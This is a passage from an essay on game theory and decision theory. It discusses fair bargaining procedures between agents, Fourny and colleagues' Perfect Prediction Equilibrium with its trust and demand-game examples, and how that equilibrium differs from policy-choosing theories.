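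The procedure works if both sides take part, but one of them may expect to do better by staying out. In the essay's example, an AI is confident that its opponent will back down if the alternative is a fight. The AI refuses to take part because the procedure would make disagreement less harmful, so the opponent might demand more than it otherwise would. The opponent could promise not to demand more if the AI takes part, but it would be hard to verify what the opponent would have demanded without the procedure.

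These objections show that rationality alone doesn't require the fair split. They don't show that conflict is likely, and the essay's author expects capable agents to avoid most catastrophic conflicts. The fair split is most secure between close copies and when one side can read the other's policy and responds to it.

### Perfect Prediction Equilibrium

A different approach is to assume that the players always foresee each other's choices, and ask which outcomes could survive that. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, do this for games in which the players take turns. Their conditions are strict:

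- The game has finitely many possible courses, and involves no chance.
- Each player sees all the earlier moves.
- No player is ever indifferent between two outcomes.
- All of them know the game, and know that they are all rational.
- Each player believes that the others foresaw her move, and that if she had chosen differently, they would have foreseen that instead. All of them know this about each other too.

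The last condition is the one-boxer's view of Newcomb's problem applied to every player. Fourny and colleagues then eliminate outcomes using two principles. First, they discard an outcome if some player, foreseeing it, could make a different move and be sure of something better. Second, a player makes a move if every outcome that could still follow it is better for her than every outcome that could follow her other moves.

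In their main example, Peter can refuse to trade with Mary, which gives both 0, or he can trust her. If he trusts her, Mary can keep her side of the bargain, which gives both 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. The standard method for such games is backward induction, which starts with the last move. Mary would cheat, so Peter refuses. Fourny and colleagues argue instead that if Peter foresaw being cheated, he would refuse, so nobody can both foresee that outcome and reach it. They therefore discard it. Trusting Mary then leads only to 1 each, so Peter trusts her and she keeps her side.

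They prove that exactly one outcome always survives this process, and that it is Pareto optimal. If one accepts the assumption about foresight, this solves the selection problem for the games the proof covers.

The causal theorist's main objection is that Peter has already trusted Mary when she moves, so she can take 2 instead of 1. Fourny and colleagues reply that they assume only that Peter would have foreseen it and refused if Mary had been going to cheat, not that she can affect the past. They regard this assumption as one of two rational ways to think about the past. But Peter needs Mary to think this way too. If *c* is his probability that she keeps her side, his expected payoff from trusting her is *c* − (1 − *c*), so he should trust her only if *c* is above 1/2. The uniqueness of the equilibrium doesn't make Mary more likely to keep her side, because it follows from assuming that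 both players already think this way.

The theory also doesn't favour fair divisions. The number-demand game itself falls outside it, because the players write their numbers without seeing each other's. But suppose one program first demands either 9 or 5 out of 10, and a second program then accepts or refuses. To avoid ties, let the payoffs after a refusal differ slightly:

| First program's demand | If the second accepts | If the second refuses |
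|---|---|---|
| 9 | First gets 9, second gets 1 | First gets 0, second gets 0.2 |
| 5 | First gets 5, second gets 5 | First gets 0.1, second gets 0 |

If the first program predicted that the second would refuse a demand of 9, it would demand 5 instead, which guarantees it at least 0.1. The first principle therefore rules out that refusal. Acceptance is then the only possible outcome of demanding 9, and it gives the first program more than any outcome of demanding 5. So the first program demands 9, and the second accepts 1.

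A policy-choosing theorist would advise the second program to refuse a demand of 9. The first program would foresee the refusal and demand 5, so the second would get 5 instead of 1. The players in Fourny and colleagues' theory would take one box in Newcomb's problem, as policy-choosing theorists recommend, but the two approaches disagree here. Policy-choosing theorists treat the refusal as part of a policy that the first program takes into account, even though the refusal never has to be carried out. Fourny and colleagues discard the refusal because it could never be the foreseen outcome.
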